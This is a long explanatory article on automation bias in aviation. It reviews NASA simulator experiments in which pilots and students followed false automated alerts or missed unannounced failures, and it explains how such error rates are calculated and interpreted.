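# How often pilots, drone operators and air traffic controllers follow wrong automation or miss what it fails to announce

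## What is counted when an operator follows a wrong cue or misses an unannounced event?

Airline pilots, drone operators and air traffic controllers work with computers that monitor equipment, predict trouble and recommend actions. This automation is usually right. When it gives a wrong message, or gives none although something has failed, the operator may still be able to detect the error from other instruments, the radar picture or the view outside. Since the early 1990s, researchers have planted wrong messages and unannounced failures in simulators and counted how many people follow the message or miss the failure.

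One explanation of these errors is usually called *automation bias*. In 1998, *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, applied the term to errors people make when an automated cue becomes a "heuristic replacement" for careful looking and thinking, meaning that they use the cue as a mental shortcut instead of checking the other information available. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, later applied the term to people who rely too much on AI systems. The aviation experiments mostly concern simpler equipment, such as warning displays, alarms and route planners.

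### What the equipment does

The reference article *Flight Management System* describes an airliner's flight management computer, which holds the pre-programmed route, works from a large database and keeps updating the aircraft's position from navigation aids that it selects automatically. The autopilot can fly that route. Bombardier's *Automatic Flight Control System* (2004), a manual for flight crews, also describes a flight director, which gives steering commands for the pilot to follow by hand. A pilot may therefore switch between supervising the automation and carrying out its instructions.

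In *Alerts and Cues on the Flight Deck*, Berman, Kochan and colleagues (2017) compared the alerting systems of five airliners. On the Boeing 777, the engine indicating and crew alerting system (EICAS) is the cockpit display that shows engine readings and warning messages. It groups messages by severity, with warnings in red and cautions in amber, and puts the newest message at the top of its group. The electronic checklist is on a separate screen. When the pilot presses a button, the checklist for the message appears; if several messages are showing, the pilot chooses from a list. The equivalent system on the Airbus A320 shows the message and the corrective steps on one display, ranks them by urgency and removes each step as the crew completes it. On either aircraft, a wrong message can lead the crew directly to a procedure for a problem that does not exist.

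An alerting computer that is working correctly can also give advice that is wrong for the situation. Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, describe Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380 whose engine broke apart after take-off from Singapore in November 2010. Debris damaged many systems at once. The crew spent a long time on the actions listed on the display, often repeating them, while a fuel leak put the aircraft further out of balance. Eventually they set the list aside, worked out which systems still functioned and landed safely.

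Drone operators get a different kind of help. Target-cueing software marks places in the camera picture where a vehicle or person of interest may be, a health monitor sounds an alert when a reading from the aircraft's systems leaves its normal range, and route software proposes a path. This help matters more when one person looks after several aircraft. Wohleber et al. (2019), who studied 131 participants in a simulation of that job, point out that the operator has to switch attention between subtasks. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues gave participants a health monitor to use while they carried out a demanding mission and searched the ground below, so checking a gauge meant looking away from another task.

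The main aid for controllers is the conflict probe, software that warns when two aircraft are predicted to come too close. *Decision Support Tools*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) rules for controllers, describes how the probe for high-altitude and cruising traffic works. The software uses flight plans, forecast winds, radar tracks and aircraft performance data to predict each aircraft's path, then checks for conflicts between those paths, or between a path and restricted airspace. Controllers must evaluate each alert. They can try out a change of route or altitude in the software before they issue it, but the rules forbid them to use a predicted position in place of the radar position. The FAA tells controllers to keep using the probe when current wind forecasts are missing, but to bear in mind that this may affect the alerts.

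### Commission errors and omission errors

A *commission error* happens when an operator acts on a wrong automated directive, warning or recommendation although other available information contradicts it. A driver makes one by following satellite navigation past a visible no-entry sign. A pilot makes one by shutting down an engine after a fire message appears on the EICAS (engine-indicating and crew-alerting system), even though the engine temperature reads normal and no fire bell rings. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes an experiment in which the experimenters reminded pilots of five other indications of a fire before presenting a false fire message on the EICAS.

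An *omission error* is a failure to respond to an event because the automation did not announce it. For example, someone types "form" for "from" and sends the letter with the mistake in it because the spell-checker did not mark the word. In a cockpit, an *unannunciated event* is one that no alert, message or light points out, though the crew can see it on another display. If hydraulic pressure drifts out of its normal range and only the gauge shows it, a crew that fails to respond because there was no alert has made an omission error.

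Berman and colleagues define a false positive alert as one that appears when the condition behind it is absent, and a false negative alert as the lack of an alert when the condition is present. Both are machine errors. They lead to operator error only if the operator follows the false alert (a commission error) or misses the unannounced condition (an omission error).

The nuclear industry uses "omission" and "commission" more broadly. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) draft handbook on human reliability, an omission is any failure to perform a task or a step of it, and a commission is any task or step performed incorrectly. A pilot who forgets a checklist item makes an omission error by the handbook's definition, but by the aviation researchers' definition only if the automation should have prompted the item and did not.

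Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, link commission and omission errors to two other terms common in this literature, *compliance* and *reliance*. Compliance means acting because a warning appears, and when undue it produces commission errors. Reliance means taking no action because the system indicates that all is well, and when undue it produces omission errors. Alberdi and colleagues object to the common assumption that such errors show complacency. An operator may know that an aid is imperfect and still depend on it to save attention for other work. False alerts can also take up so much time that the operator never finishes searching the raw data, so the aid can contribute to a miss even if the operator never trusted it.

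An omission error is defined as missing an event because the aid was silent, which is hard to establish in any single case. An experimenter can see that a pilot missed an event and that the aid was silent, but not whether the silence caused the miss.

### How an experimenter plants a failure

The basic design of these experiments has changed little in thirty years. Participants learn to use the simulator and its automation, which works correctly at first. At a scripted moment, the automation displays a false message or fails to report a failure the experimenter has introduced. The instruments that show the true state keep working. The experimenter records what participants do and how long they go without acting.

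*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes a laboratory experiment in which 80 undergraduates performed W/PANES, a simplified NASA flight task. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone, and pressed another when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Each student met 100 such events over eight trials, each lasting a little more than eight minutes. Forty of the students had an automated aid that announced events and directed the response. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong directive for six others. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

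Each of those twelve occasions is an *opportunity*, meaning that the automation is wrong or silent and the operator could commit the error. The gauges must be accurate for an occasion to count. If they were wrong too, checking them could not have prevented the mistake of a student who followed the aid.

Evidence can be "available" to different degrees. It may appear right beside the false message or on a page that the operator has to call up. Berman and colleagues note that the A320 automatically displays a diagram of the malfunctioning system, whereas on the Boeing 777 the pilot must select the diagram by hand. The same planted failure could therefore be much easier for a pilot to detect on one aircraft than on the other.

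### The probability, and what it leaves out

Dividing errors by opportunities gives an estimate of the *conditional error probability*, the chance that an operator errs, given that the automation has already been wrong or silent in a stated situation:

P(error | automation wrong or silent, situation)

The vertical bar means "given". The NRC handbook calculates human error probabilities in the same way, from the numbers of errors and opportunities, but avoids the word "rate" because some readers would think it meant errors per hour. Aviation researchers use "error rate" to mean errors per opportunity or per person. Engineers want these figures to calculate the reliability of whole systems, and a later NRC report collects human error data for this purpose from simulators, real operations and published experiments.

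The situation can matter as much as the automation. It includes the kind of failure, the visibility of the contradicting evidence, the workload and the operator's experience. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, illustrate its effect with hypothetical but realistic figures for reading breast X-rays with a computer that marks suspicious areas. When the computer fails to mark a cancer, the reader misses it with probability 0.18 if the case is easy and 0.90 if it is difficult. The average miss rate therefore depends on the mix of easy and difficult cases. In their example, reducing the share of difficult cases from 20 to 10 per cent lowers the overall chance of a missed cancer from 0.235 to 0.189, with no change in the reader or the computer. These overall figures count the computer's successes as well as its failures.

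A conditional error probability does not include the chance that the automation fails, nor the chance that the operator's error ends in an accident. For accidents that come about in this way, the three multiply:

P(accident) = P(automation wrong or silent) × P(error | automation wrong or silent) × P(accident | automation wrong or silent, and error)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a false fire message appears on one flight in 100,000, that half the pilots who see it shut down the healthy engine, and that one such shutdown in 1,000 leads to an accident. That gives five accidents per billion flights, so an error that pilots make half the time when the message appears can still rarely cause an accident. The NRC handbook also separates errors from their consequences. It says an operator who spills coffee on the floor has made the same error as one who spills it on the control panel, but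 was lucky. In a cockpit, the second pilot may also catch the error before it does harm.

### Choices that change the number

Two studies can observe similar behaviour and report quite different figures, partly because of what they put into the fraction. Take 20 pilots with five opportunities each, who make 30 errors between them. Per opportunity the rate is 0.30. If six pilots made all the errors, 30 per cent of the pilots erred at least once; if fifteen pilots made two errors each, 75 per cent did. A headline such as "three quarters of pilots followed a false alert" needs the number of alerts beside it. (Repeated errors by one person also carry less statistical information than the same number of errors by different people.)

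The *first failure* is the first automation error that an operator meets in a study, and many researchers report it separately. Until then the operator has seen the aid work correctly, as is normal in service. Afterwards the operator knows that it can fail. Strigini and colleagues expect users to change with experience, becoming either more complacent about an aid or better at spotting its failures. An average over all failures mixes these stages. For example, the drone simulation by Wickens and colleagues included health monitors that were only 60 per cent reliable, and a participant who has met many false alerts or misses is in a different position from someone meeting the first. The drawback of using first failures is that each participant supplies only one.

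The number of errors also depends on how responses are scored. Skitka counted an omission only if a student did not respond at all to the unannounced event, because even pressing the wrong button showed that the student had noticed something. A stricter rule would have produced more errors. The gauges returned to normal after ten seconds in the red zone, so a student who needed longer had missed the event. When a directive was false, only a response that matched it counted as a commission error. Scoring is harder in cockpit studies, because a pilot who sees a false fire message might reduce power on the engine but leave it running, and the experimenter has to decide in advance whether that counts as an error.

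People also overlook things when they have no automation, so some studies give a second group the same events without the aid. The *excess error rate* is the error rate with the automation minus the error rate on the same event without it. Strigini and colleagues warn against measuring an aid's benefit by comparing occasions when it failed with occasions when it worked, because a person who receives wrong advice may perform differently than they would with no advice at all.

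When an aid recommends one of several options, such as a route, commission errors can be compared with the choices of an unaided group. People without the aid can still choose the bad option, and the experimenter can count how many do. Skitka held that an unaided comparison is logically impossible because nobody can obey a directive they never received. That is true, but it doesn't prevent the experimenter from counting bad choices.

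In an invented example, 20 pilots fly a simulator with an alerting aid. Hydraulic pressure falls once during the flight and the gauge shows it, but the aid stays silent, and 12 pilots miss the event. Another 20 pilots fly the same scenario without the aid, and 4 miss it. The conditional error probability with the aid is estimated at 12/20, or 0.60, which is the estimate of how often pilots will miss this event when the aid is silent. The error rate without the aid is 4/20, or 0.20. The excess error rate is therefore 0.40, which measures how much worse pilots with the aid do than pilots who never had it. Both the 0.60 and the 0.40 have wide margins of error because the groups are so small.

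Even with an excess of that size, the aid could still reduce misses overall. Suppose it announces 99 out of 100 such pressure drops, and pilots miss 1 per cent of those it announces and 60 per cent of those it doesn't. Weighting the two rates by how often each case occurs, as Strigini and colleagues do in their model, gives 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.60, or about 0.016. Pilots would then miss about 16 pressure drops in every 1,000 with the aid, compared with 200 without it.

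## How often did airline pilots err in the NASA cockpit experiments of the 1990s?

Two figures from NASA's cockpit experiments appear often in writing about automation bias. In one experiment, 75 per cent of crews with an automatic checklist shut down the wrong engine. In another, every pilot who saw a false engine fire message shut down the engine. Kathleen Mosier, a psychologist at NASA's Ames Research Center in California and later at San Francisco State University, worked on both experiments and on a third, published in 2001, that put two pilots in the cockpit.

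### A bird strike with three kinds of checklist

Airline crews work through a checklist at each stage of a flight and after any failure. To find out whether electronic checklists would reduce crew errors, Asaf Degani and Everett Palmer of Ames compared two designs with paper checklists (*Electronic checklists*, 1991). The manual-sensed checklist required the crew to acknowledge every item, while the automatic-sensed checklist marked completed items without acknowledgement.

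*Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications* (Segal, 1994) uses the video recordings of the same flights and explains the checklist designs in more detail. With the manual version, a pilot touched a line such as "Flaps 25°" on the screen, and the computer checked the actual flap setting. The list moved on if the setting was right, and the line turned amber if it was wrong. The automatic version scanned the whole list as soon as the pilot called it up and showed the finished items in green. It could sense about 70 per cent of the items, so the pilot dealt only with the unfinished ones and those it could not sense. Crews with the paper version read from a printed card and a booklet.

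Twenty-four pilots from one major US airline flew as twelve two-person crews, with four crews using each kind of checklist. After a day of training, they flew three short routine legs in northern California and then took off from San Francisco for Los Angeles. To make the flights realistic, the experimenters had air traffic controllers speak to the crews by radio and someone playing the gate agent bring the paperwork up to the cockpit.

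Before the last take-off, the crew heard of birds near the end of the runway. Soon after the aircraft left the ground, a fire warning light came on for nine seconds, together with an aural warning of "Engine Fire". No other instrument showed a fire, but both engines had lost performance. The right one was worse, with very little thrust and very low readings. At about the same time, another aircraft reported a bird strike. The crew had to decide what was wrong and what to do about the engines while returning to San Francisco. All twelve crews landed safely.

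Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) counted leaving both engines running as good performance and shutting one down as poor performance. They reported that one of the four paper crews, two of the four manual-sensed crews and three of the four automatic-sensed crews shut down an engine. One of those three automatic-sensed crews restarted it immediately. According to Segal, the crews shut down the left engine, although the real problem was on the right.

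The 25 and 75 per cent are therefore one crew and three crews. (Aviation Today gave the first figure as a percentage of pilots, but both are percentages of crews.) Segal points out that the 1992 analysis did not include rigorous statistical tests, and eight crews can establish little. Suppose that the checklist made no difference, and that the same four of the eight paper and automatic-sensed crews would have shut down an engine with either checklist. Random assignment would still have put at least three of those four crews in the automatic group in 17 of the 70 possible allocations, or about one time in four.

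### What did the checklist advise?

In Segal's account, all twelve crews received the same brief fire warning, and any given procedure had the same number of action items in all three checklist formats. The formats differed in how the crew kept track of the items. By that account, the misleading cue was the fire warning, and the electronic checklist affected how the crew got from the warning to a decision. The result is sometimes described instead as a case of an electronic checklist naming the wrong engine.

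The crews with the paper checklist had also seen the automated warning, so their results do not show what pilots do without automation. The difference of 50 percentage points is a very imprecise estimate of the effect of automating the checklist. Birds had damaged both engines, so the warning was not false in the way that a planted message about a healthy engine is. A crew that shut down the left engine may have trusted the warning too much, or it may have misread a confusing set of instruments.

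The crews' conversations give some idea of why the checklist might matter. Mosier found that crews discussed fewer pieces of information the more automated their checklist was, and that crews who left both engines running discussed more information about the state of the aircraft. Segal counted all the pilots' remarks to each other, whatever their content, and found no difference between the three groups. If both counts are right, the crews with electronic checklists talked as much as the others but exchanged fewer facts about the problem. A checklist that keeps track of its own items plausibly gives the crew fewer reasons to pause and ask whether it is the right one. Degani and Palmer raised a related concern, presenting evidence of a possible drawback to checklists that monitor the crew's work for them.

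Crews that shut down an engine made 58 per cent of their remarks during the emergency, compared with 45 per cent for crews that did not. Segal could not tell whether the extra talk led to the shutdown or followed from it, so the recordings cannot show that short discussions caused the shutdowns.

### Pilots flying alone with a false fire message

The engines in the checklist study really were damaged, so the experiment could not show whether pilots erred because they trusted a warning or because the diagnosis was difficult. The experiment that Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick published in 1998 made these causes easier to separate. About two dozen pilots of "glass-cockpit" airliners, which have computer screens in place of most of the old dials, each flew a simulator alone. According to Aviation Today, the simulated flights went from Los Angeles to San Francisco, and the displays were very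 similar to those of a Boeing 747-400.

During the flights, the automation mishandled three instructions. It did not load an altitude clearance correctly, did not carry out a heading change as commanded, and entered the wrong frequency into the radio. No alert announced these errors, so a pilot could notice them only by comparing the instructions with the cockpit displays.

Pilots missed about 55 per cent of the events overall, an average of 1.65 of the three that each pilot faced. These events differed greatly in importance. A pilot on the wrong frequency will probably find out when nobody answers, but one who levels off at the wrong altitude may come too close to another aircraft before anyone notices. The 55 per cent also includes any events the pilots would have missed if they had set the altitude, heading and frequency by hand. The experiment had no group that did so, and the researchers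 made that comparison with students.

To test for commission errors, the experimenters showed each pilot one false EICAS message that an engine was on fire. They had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of fire. None of these appeared, and the engine readings stayed normal. Every pilot shut down the engine, though Aviation Today says "virtually all the pilots" did. Because each pilot saw only one such message, the rate per pilot is the same as the rate per opportunity.

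In a questionnaire after the flight, the pilots answered that an EICAS message alone was not enough to diagnose an engine fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. This was the opposite of what they had just done. Ignorance of the rule therefore cannot explain the shutdowns, although the pilots had had time to reflect on the flight before they answered.

### Phantom memory

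When the pilots explained their decision in the debriefing, 67 per cent of them recalled at least one further sign of fire that had not been there. The researchers called this *phantom memory*.

The phantom memories remove much of the contradiction between the questionnaire and the shutdown. A pilot who believes there was a fire bell as well as a message can consistently hold that a message alone is not enough. These pilots may have applied their rule correctly to cues they only thought they had seen. The remaining third had no phantom memories, so they either acted against their own rule or adopted it only when they filled in the questionnaire.

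It is unclear when the false belief began. It may have formed in the cockpit. In a real engine fire the message, the bell and the lights come on together, so the message could lead a pilot to expect the other signs and assume they were present without looking. Or the false memory may have formed in the debriefing. Someone explaining to a researcher why they just shut down an engine has a motive to remember good grounds for it, and people commonly fill gaps in a memory with what usually happens. If the belief formed in the cockpit, reminding pilots to look for a second sign may do little, because they think they have already found one. If it formed afterwards, it does little to explain why they acted. The researchers could not tell which happened from what pilots recalled after the flight. They would have had to stop the simulator just before the shutdown and question the pilots, or record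 where the pilots were looking.

In the final report to NASA on the later student studies, Skitka gave two explanations of commission errors. People may act before they look for other information, or they may see it and give it less weight than the automated message. Phantom memory fits the first explanation better, because pilots who had noticed the normal readings and discounted them would have had less reason to report signs of fire that did not exist. Phantom memory also suggests that people can skip the check and still believe they made it.

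*Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) puts the problem in more general terms by distinguishing two tests of a judgement. *Correspondence* means that the judgement matches the facts of the outside world, and *coherence* means that the pieces of information behind it are consistent with each other. Early pilots judged height and distance by eye from imperfect cues, and with experience they could do so intuitively, by recognising a familiar pattern. Modern instruments are far more accurate, but only as long as they agree. Pilots have to check this by comparing them step by step, which is hard to do by intuition. Mosier argues that many if not most errors of judgement in electronic cockpits are failures to notice that one item does not fit with the rest.

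Mosier's best-known example is the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. The pilots apparently intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees and set "–33" on the control unit. In the mode that was active, this setting commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft hit high ground several miles short of the airport. The number looked right but did not fit the mode, just as the fire message in the 1998 experiment did not fit the normal engine readings. A pilot who recognises the pattern of an engine fire from its most prominent sign could easily overlook that other signs are missing, and might later remember seeing them. This would explain phantom memory, though the experiment did not test that explanation.

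### Did accountability help?

The 1998 experiment also tested whether holding pilots accountable for their performance would reduce errors. Psychologists had reason to expect that people who must justify their decisions would think more carefully about them. The difference in errors between the pilots who were held accountable and the others was not significant.

Whatever group they had been in, pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other cues and less likely to make errors.

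This second result is positive, but it is weaker evidence than the first. The researchers decided which pilots would be in the accountable group, so the pilots' characters should have been roughly balanced between the groups, but they did not assign the feeling of accountability. A conscientious pilot may both feel accountable and check more, in which case making a careless pilot feel accountable might change nothing. The causation could also go the other way, because pilots who knew they had caught several problems had good reason to describe themselves as responsible. Finally, the comparison was *post hoc*, meaning that the researchers chose it after the experiment. When researchers can divide a small group in many ways, one of the divisions may well show a difference by chance.

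The experiment divided only about two dozen pilots between conditions, so it was likely to detect only a large effect and may have missed a smaller benefit from accountability. All the pilots in both groups shut down the engine after the false fire message, so that event could not show a difference between them.

### Does a second pilot catch the error?

Airliners carry two pilots, partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. The pilots in the 1998 study flew alone, so their error rates might be higher than those in an airline cockpit. Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and McDonnell addressed this in an experiment published in 2001, which tested professional two-person crews with the same kinds of event, including the false engine fire.

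The crews still made omission and commission errors, and some crew members had phantom memories of the fire too. Training some crews to recognise automation bias had no detectable effect, and neither did display prompts reminding crews to verify automated information. The best predictors of a crew's performance were how well it had done on a control flight and how important the event was.

Training had a different effect on students. In a parallel student experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. An instruction to distrust a computer may be easier to follow in a simplified task learned an hour ago than in a cockpit, where pilots have years of practice in responding to a fire message. Teams in the student experiment made just as many errors as people working alone.

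The professional experiment had no pilots flying alone, which makes it hard to say how much the second pilot helped. The obvious comparison is with the solo pilots of 1998, but those were different people in a different experiment. The lack of a solo group matters because errors could persist in crews even if the second pilot helped a great deal. Suppose that each pilot in a crew misses an unannounced event 55 per cent of the time, independently of the other. Both miss it with probability

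0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.30.

If two pilots missed events independently of each other, a crew would still miss 30 per cent of them, compared with 55 per cent for a solo pilot. If both pilots always missed the same events, the crew would also miss 55 per cent. Only a comparison of crews and solo pilots on the same events, in the same simulator, could show where real crews fall between these extremes.

Two pilots may not check independently. They see the same message at the same moment, and they have learned from the same airline that such messages are nearly always right. They also divide the work. In the checklist study, one pilot flew while the other ran the checklist, so the flying pilot followed the checklist mainly by watching and listening. Segal found that with the electronic checklists, a larger share of the flying pilot's glances at the colleague's screen came while the colleague was working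 on it. A pilot who watches this way can see what the other is doing, but not whether it is correct. Even with two pilots, five of the eight crews with electronic checklists shut down the left engine.

The second pilot may also have too little time to intervene. Segal quotes a captain's report to NASA's confidential incident database about a horn that sounded at 35,000 feet to warn of a loss of cabin pressure. Before the captain could silence the horn and analyse the problem, the first officer had begun an emergency descent, following the procedure exactly. "No discussion, just down we go!" the captain wrote. The warning may well have been correct, in which case it was good that the first officer acted quickly. But the first officer would have responded the same way to a false warning, and the captain would have had no chance to stop the descent.

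### Is it a mistake to shut down an engine on a fire warning?

Both headline figures count an engine shutdown as an error. Many pilots would object that an engine fire can spread to other systems, while an airliner can fly and land with one engine out. Shutting down an engine because of a false warning means losing some thrust and having to divert, but leaving it running during a real fire could be much worse.

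The objection can be put as a simple inequality. Let *p* be the probability that there really is a fire, given the message and everything else the pilot can see. Let *F* be the cost of leaving a burning engine running and *S* the cost of shutting down a healthy one. Shutting down has the lower expected cost when

*p* × *F* > (1 − *p*) × *S*, or equivalently *p* > *S* / (*S* + *F*).

If an unattended fire is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary shutdown (an invented ratio), shutting down is the better choice whenever the probability of a fire is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent. A pilot could therefore be right to act on the message even while thinking it very likely false.

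In their 2017 report for NASA, Mosier and colleagues describe a 2007 accident in which an engine on American Airlines Flight 1400, an MD-82, caught fire during the climb out of St. Louis. The crew interrupted the engine fire checklist several times for other tasks, such as telling the flight attendants that they were going back. They were late in completing important steps, including cutting off fuel to the burning engine. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the delay contributed to the hydraulic and electrical failures that followed.

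The argument against shutting down an engine is that losing it is serious if the other one is in doubt. FAA's *Boeing 737-400* describes an accident in which a fan blade broke in the left engine and the crew, believing that the right engine had failed, shut that one down. The vibration had stopped as soon as they reduced thrust on the right engine, which seemed to confirm their diagnosis. The flight went normally until the aircraft was 2.4 nautical miles from the runway at their diversion airport, when the left engine lost thrust and its fire warning came on. The crew could not restart the right engine, and the aircraft crashed about half a mile short. The accident shows what *S* can amount to when the remaining engine is the damaged one, although it was not a commission error of the kind the experiments tested, because no false automated message misled the crew.

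The crews in the 1992 experiment were in a similar position. With the left engine off, they depended on a right engine that gave very little thrust. This makes *S* high, which raises the threshold. The warning had stopped after nine seconds and there was no other sign of fire, which lowers *p*. The case for calling the shutdown an error is therefore strong, although every crew landed safely. In the 1998 experiment, the message was also the only sign of engine trouble, but an unnecessary shutdown was less dangerous, which weakens the case against the pilots.

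The inequality leaves out a third option, which is to take a few seconds to check the other indications first. In the 1998 experiment, the missing signs and normal readings would have lowered *p* considerably, and a pilot who had checked them and still shut down the engine would be hard to fault. The argument from caution therefore supports a quick shutdown better than it supports an unchecked one. Flight 1400 doesn't justify skipping the check either, because that crew lost time to interruptions, not to looking at the engine instruments. The pilots' own answers also count against them, since they said it would be safer to leave the engine running if the message was all they had.

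Skitka's report to NASA raises another explanation, an *action bias*, or general preference for acting over doing nothing. If that is why the pilots shut down the engine, the 100 per cent figure overstates how much they relied on the automation. A false message telling them to leave a burning engine alone would have been a useful comparison, because anyone who followed it would have trusted the automation despite the urge to act.

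Experts also disagreed about the 1992 crews. A highly experienced pilot observed and rated every crew from the cockpit. In the overall ratings for communication and decision making, the automatic-sensed crews averaged 4.3 out of 5 and the paper crews 3.9, even though three times as many automatic-sensed crews had shut down an engine. When the observer rated individual pilots on the emergency alone, the automatic-sensed group did no worse than the paper group, but not significantly better. Two former airline captains later rated the videotapes, but they gave nearly everyone a 3, so their ratings barely distinguished the groups. Segal blamed the rating scales for much of the disagreement and also thought that a score of "engine on" or "engine off" was too crude a measure of a crew's performance.

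By definition, all the pilots in 1998 made a commission error, whether or not caution could justify it. The 100 per cent is a sound count of the pilots who acted on the message, but not of those who made an unreasonable decision. The 1992 figures depend more on the scoring rule. If a shutdown that the crew immediately reversed does not count, the automatic-sensed crews' error rate falls from 75 to 50 per cent, or two cases out of four, the same as the manual-sensed crews'.

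## How many of the errors would have happened without the automation?

A raw error rate includes both errors that the automation caused and errors that people would have made anyway. The airline pilots' miss rate of about 55 per cent in 1998 may include both kinds, but no comparison group flew without the automation, so the share of each is unknown.

Figures for wrong advice have the same weakness. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an aid recommended a manoeuvre to the left or the right, and participants followed its advice in 56.6 per cent of the trials in which it was wrong. Someone who ignored the aid and tossed a coin would have matched the wrong advice half the time. Participants followed correct advice 75.3 per cent of the time, so they were not simply guessing, but we cannot tell from the 56.6 per cent alone how often they would have made the worse choice unaided.

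Researchers sometimes use an assumption to estimate how many errors the automation caused and how many would have happened anyway. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023), participants searched for targets while a headset displayed cues. When an icon cue was wrong, they made errors 60 per cent of the time. The researchers assumed that half of these errors came from blindly following the cue and half from the participants' own fallible judgement. They could measure the split instead by having a group do the same task without the cues.

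### The same six events with and without an aid

In a study that Skitka and two colleagues published in 1999, forty students with an automated aid and forty without it met the same 100 events in W/PANES, a simplified flight task. The aid did not announce six of the events: two map points, two single gauges in the red zone and two occasions when several gauges went red together.

The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of these six events (41 per cent), and the unaided students missed 0.18 (3 per cent), so the excess error rate is about 38 percentage points. More than nine in ten of the aided students' misses would not have happened without the aid. Based on the variance given in the report, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 0.7 events, or 11 percentage points, either way, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

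The unaided students noticed nearly everything but often responded wrongly. The 3 per cent covers only failures to notice, because any button press counted as a detection on the six silent events. On the 88 events for which the aid worked properly, only the correct response counted, and the unaided students got 82 per cent right.

In discussing the results, Skitka puts the aided students' accuracy on the six unannounced events at 65 per cent, but their mean of 2.44 misses implies that they responded to only 59 per cent. Counting wrong buttons as errors cannot explain the difference, because it would lower the accuracy further. The 65 per cent is probably a mistake, since the same students followed false directives 65 per cent of the time. Aviation Today, reporting on the 1999 article, says the students missed 41 per cent of the events, which agrees with the mean.

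On average, the students underrated the aid, estimating that it announced about 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. Overestimating its reliability therefore probably doesn't explain the misses, though students could still stop looking at the gauges while believing that the aid missed one event in five. Students who thought the aid made them more accurate, or that it let them hand over responsibility, tended to make more errors of both kinds, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.66. However, they answered these questions after the task, so their opinions may partly reflect how they had used the aid.

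### Why the aided students still did better overall

Over all 100 events, the aided students averaged 88.67 correct responses and the unaided students 83.68. The aid made students much worse on a few events and somewhat better on many. The published means make it possible to reconstruct the totals:

| Events | Aided | Unaided | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
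| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
| 6 with a false directive | 2.08 | 6.01 | −3.93 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

The aided column adds up exactly to the published total if the students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 silent events, which is further evidence against the 65 per cent figure. The unaided column adds up only if the students without the aid received full credit for all six events with a false directive, presumably because they had no directive to follow. If they had got their usual 82 per cent of these events right, they would have lost about one more point, and the aid's advantage would have been six events instead of five.

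A student who always obeyed the aid would have scored 88, almost the same as the aided group's average. The students in that group made errors on about five of the 88 events that the aid handled properly and avoided errors on between five and six of its twelve failures, so they added almost as many errors as they prevented.

The overall benefit depends on how often the aid fails. In this experiment, it was wrong or silent on 12 per cent of events. If people's error rates stayed the same, the advantage would disappear once the aid failed on about one event in five. This figure is rough, because people would probably rely less on an aid that failed so often. It also weights every event equally, which is reasonable for button presses but not for a cockpit, where one missed warning may matter more than a hundred routine responses.

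The aid did not measurably free the students' attention for other work. They tracked no better than the unaided group and found the task just as difficult.

### False directives

The aided students followed 3.92 of the six false directives on average, or 65 per cent, although they knew that the gauges and the map were always right. The results cover 39 of the 40 students:

| False directives followed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
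|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage of students | 2.6 | 5.1 | 17.9 | 15.4 | 12.8 | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| Number of students | 1 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 9 |

Nine students followed every false directive and only one followed none. The average therefore describes few individuals well.

Skitka did not calculate an unaided error rate for these events, but the routine events suggest an upper limit. Unaided students missed or responded wrongly to 18 per cent of the routine events. If the events with false directives were about equally hard, unaided students would have pressed the wrong button that the aid named less than 18 per cent of the time. The error rate with the aid would then be at least 47 percentage points higher.

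Other tasks have a higher baseline. In an experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, one group classified images of tissue samples with recommendations from a biased AI and another group did so without them. On the ten critical samples, the assisted group made 2.21 errors on average and the unassisted group 0.69. The unassisted rate would account for almost a third of the assisted group's errors, compared with about 7 per cent of the aided students' misses in W/PANES. Because this share varies between tasks, no standard correction can turn a raw error rate into an effect of automation.

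The false directives were always instructions to press something, so the action bias that may have affected the pilots could also have contributed to these errors. Skitka tested this with written scenarios. In one, students had to decide whether to shut down a nuclear reactor when a computer and the gauges disagreed. The computer recommended the shutdown for half of them, and the gauges indicated it for the other half. The average scores imply that students chose the shutdown 68 per cent of the time when the computer favoured it and 69 per cent when the gauges did, so they preferred action to inaction by about the same margin in both cases.

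In another scenario, both the computer and the gauges called for action. Seventy students imagined hearing a bang and smelling smoke in flight. The computer reported a fire in one engine, while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. The students knew how reliable each source was and mostly chose the more reliable one. On average, they had no preference for the computer.

Skitka concluded from these choices that people make commission errors because they don't look at the other information, rather than because they discount it. The scenarios support this only indirectly, because students read both recommendations, along with the reliability of each, without time pressure. A student who weighs two written recommendations sensibly may still discount a gauge during a busy task. Given the reactor result, some of the 65 per cent could also come from a preference for action, but choices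 on paper cannot show how much.

### A second student and a prompt to verify

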